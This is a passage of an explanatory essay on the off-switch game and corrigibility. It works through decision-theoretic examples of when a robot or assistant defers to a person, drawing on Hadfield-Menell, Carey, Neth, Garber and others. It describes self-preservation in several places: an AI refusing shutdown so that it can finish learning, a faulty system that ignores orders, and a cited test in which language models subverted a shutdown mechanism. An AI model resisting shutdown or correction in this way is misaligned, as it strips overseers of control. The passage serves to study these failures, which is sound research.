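If the robot can first make a private check that is right 80% of the time, the average advantage of deferring falls from 0.5 to 0.3. After a favourable result, acting is worth 1.4 and deferring 1.6, an advantage of 0.2. After an unfavourable result, deferring is worth 0.4 more than switching itself off, which the robot would otherwise do. A perfect check would reduce the advantage to zero.

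The robot still defers as long as deferring doesn't reduce the value. But suppose deferring takes up some of the person's time, which reduces the value by 0.25. Without the check, the robot would defer, because deferring is worth 0.75 and acting alone is worth 0.5. After a favourable check, deferring is worth 1.35 and acting alone is worth 1.4, so the robot acts alone. After an unfavourable check, it still defers.

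The robot estimates that this new policy is worth 0.775, only 0.025 more than always asking. Yet in half of all cases the person no longer decides, and in a tenth of all cases the robot takes a bad action that she would have stopped. If the check is only 60% accurate and the robot doesn't know this, the average falls to 0.675, which is 0.075 less than always asking and a loss three times as large as the gain the robot expected.

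Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot does best when its uncertainty about what people want matches the evidence, and that excessive doubt does more harm when it has more actions to choose from. Designers could make the robot less certain so that it asks more often, but a robot with no idea what people want can't tell which action to propose.

### When the agent has learned all it can

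In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about its objective only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this into an objection they call the problem of *fully updated deference*.

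*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that quotes both sides of the debate, describes an AI system that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch, so it concludes that blue was wrong. Letting people switch it off and pursue their own goals may now be better than guessing between red paperclips and yellow staples. But it can do better still by refusing to switch off, finding out which of those options people prefer, and making that. If people wanted something else, the system's uncertainty has not protected them.

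Once the agent has learned all it expects to learn, the person's decision is of no further use to it, and it will maximise the average of the remaining candidate measures of success. An agent that foresees this also has a reason to avoid being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and act later.

This matters only because the agent might reach the wrong objective. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person giving it orders knows which. In one system out of ten, the programmers have made a sign error, so the system values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. It takes that action whatever she says, because it uses her orders only as evidence about θ and prefers the risky action for either value. This loses 50 in 5% of all cases,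 enough to make the average result negative.

Carey's faulty system fails to defer because its model is wrong, even if it still has something to learn, while the agent in Yudkowsky's objection stops deferring because it has finished learning. An agent that has finished learning with a wrong model is the most dangerous, because it sees no reason to accept correction.

If the programmers instead make the system obey every shutdown order regardless of its beliefs, the average rises to 0.9. The person orders the safe action and shuts the system down if it disobeys. This requires only one small part of the system to work, but it fails if the system can avoid situations where she can order a shutdown.

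### Keeping learning and acting together

Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, replies in the blog post that an agent could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had ruled out the true one from the start, so they should give it broad initial beliefs. Even if those beliefs left out the true objective, an objective that achieved 99.9% of its value would probably still serve people far better than what they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule anyone can now state would settle on an objective far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a system that didn't need correction but would still resist it.

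The disagreement is largely about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell is right that broad initial beliefs make this less likely. But as Carey points out, people need an off switch most when the designers' other precautions have failed, and the choice of initial beliefs is one of those precautions.

Russell's research group favours assistance games, in which the assistant shares the person's reward function but doesn't know it at first (*AssistanceZero*, 2025). *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2020 argument for this approach by Rohin Shah and others. The assistant follows a single policy for both learning and acting, rather than learning a reward function and then maximising it, so it can ask questions as it works and the person can act in ways that teach it.

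Such an assistant has no set point at which it must stop learning, and if enough is at stake, it should keep learning for a very long time. If it had a billion years to use what it learned, a thousand-year delay would be worthwhile for any chance greater than one in a million of doubling the result. Learning for longer makes a hasty mistake less likely, but it doesn't help if the assistant is misreading the evidence.

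Watching people also has limits, so an agent may still have reason to ask them what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses cases where the best actions for one goal are also among the best for another. Suppose a person takes coffee when she could have had tea. If she wanted coffee in particular, coffee was her only good choice, but if she wanted any hot drink, she could equally well have taken tea. An assistant that initially thought both goals equally likely should now give "coffee in particular" a probability of only two thirds, and asking her could settle the matter.

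*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first learning algorithms with proven efficiency for a repeated version of the game, in which the assistant sees only what the person does. It is less clear how to apply any of this to systems such as language models, because their developers train them to score well and don't give them an explicit list of possible objectives with probabilities.

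### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

In the earlier example, suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e. Deferring is then worth 1 − 1.5e, so the robot should defer if she is wrong less than a third of the time. After a favourable private check, it should defer only if she is wrong less than a ninth of the time, even if asking is free. As the robot refines its own measure, she has to be more reliable for deferring to be worthwhile.

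For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

advantage of deferring = σ² × r − |μ| × c.

r is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decision depends on the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it equally often at random.

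*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that an agent confident in its plan will tolerate little error in a person's answers about it. In one example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly, but if more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, Rob does better to book without asking. An answer might mislead him because he mishears it, or because Alice is lying or deceiving herself. If Rob instead thought the value was between −40 and 60, he would do better to ask unless more than about 31% of her answers were misleading.

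Rob could also listen to Alice while remaining free to ignore her, and he would never expect to do worse by listening. But when 2% of her answers are misleading, he will book the hotel whatever she says. Neth concludes that an agent can value learning from people and still not defer to them.

Whether Rob asks therefore depends on his initial beliefs about what Alice wants. Neth thinks designers will probably find those beliefs as hard to specify as the reward function itself, the difficulty the off-switch approach was meant to avoid. The proof also relies on the assumptions of Good's theorem, and Neth adds that updating beliefs correctly is computationally intractable in general. Neth's examples don't show how often real systems would fail to defer, but they do undermine the idea that deference is guaranteed.

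Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use a different model, in which the person sends the robot a message by choosing between options. The robot always stays under her supervision when her choices are fully rational, but when her rationality is limited, it does so only if it keeps track of how unsure it is about what she wants, instead of relying on a single best prediction. They also consider how the cost of sending a message changes the best strategy.

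People can seem irrational when they have made no mistake. A trustee who thinks life and health can't be compared, but has to choose between them, may choose differently on different days. A robot that treats this inconsistency as an error will have less reason to defer to her. One remedy is to let people say that they can't rank two options.

Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving a shutdown order priority over any gain from the task. That priority doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty, so further learning wouldn't weaken it, but designers would still have to get a real system to follow it. They cite a test in which several language models, including GPT-5, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over other instructions.

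### When each knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files, and the person knows which version of the operating system she has. The assistant knows only whether the code is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

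| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the person should agree only if she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. So even an assistant that shares the goal of a perfectly rational person can have a good reason to act without her permission.

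If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make the right choice every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI system that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. By the same reasoning, if the person can tell the system everything she has observed, she can leave the decision to it. But a partial message may not be enough, and in some of their examples the system defers less when it can share slightly more information.

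### Deferring to someone with different goals

The person in these games may be mistaken, but she isn't pursuing a separate interest. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studies when to delegate to someone whose values differ. People would need to agree almost completely with the other agent's values, and trust its beliefs, to let it make whatever decision might come up. But they can delegate one kind of decision as long as they expect a better result than they would get themselves.

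In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she decides alone, she opens it and gets 2 on average. If she defers to Bob, he can rule out one of the two wrong values before deciding whether to open it. This would raise her average to 2.33 if he shared her values. But Bob values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens it when, by her values, he should leave it closed, and sometimes does the reverse. Her average with Bob is therefore 1.92, slightly less than she gets by deciding alone.

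Another agent may also have better options. In another example, Alice can choose from three kinds of box and gets 0.67 on average. Bob reasons the same way but can also choose from two better kinds, and gets 1.9. Alice should delegate to him even if he keeps 1 for himself. Having more options can also be dangerous, because some of them may be worse.

The charity's trustees could hand their choice to an outside panel that knows the right objective. This would produce an average benefit of 9, compared with 7.8 if they chose after a single consultation of their own. But the panel's members might fund a programme they run themselves regardless of the right objective, and the average benefit would then be only 6. The trustees should therefore hand over the choice only if the chance of this is below 40%. If each month of waiting also reduces the benefit by 3% and the consultation takes a month,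 even an honest panel is worth waiting for only if it decides within about five and a half months.

### Choosing between the arrangements

In the robot example, the best arrangement depends on how reliable the person is and how much value is lost by asking her. The table gives the average value of each policy when the private check is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of hers.

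| Person's error rate | Cost of asking | Always ask | Check, then ask only if the result is unfavourable | Check, then decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.655 | 0.7 |

Higher stakes favour deference. If a bad action were worth −10 instead of −1, and the person never erred, the robot would give up 0.25 of value to ask her even after a favourable check, because acting alone would be worth −0.4. An agent has a better case for deciding alone when people can easily undo a mistake, when a delay would do serious harm, or when it already knows everything the other person could tell it.

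The agent can also give advice and leave the decision to the person. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) notes that an adviser can take more risks than a system that acts by itself, because the person can reject a bad suggestion. This suits a person who can recognise a good plan but would struggle to find one, and is less useful when the person would accept whatever the agent recommended.

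All the figures in the table assume that the robot knows how accurate its check is. If the check is really 60% accurate, a robot that decides alone gets 0.4, less than if it acted with no check. The person can test the robot's estimate of the check's accuracy by requiring the robot to ask about a random tenth of the actions it would otherwise take alone. If she never errs and each question subtracts 0.25, this lowers the average by only 0.0025 when the robot's estimate is right. She can then see whether about 20% of those actions are bad, as the robot believes, or closer to 40%.
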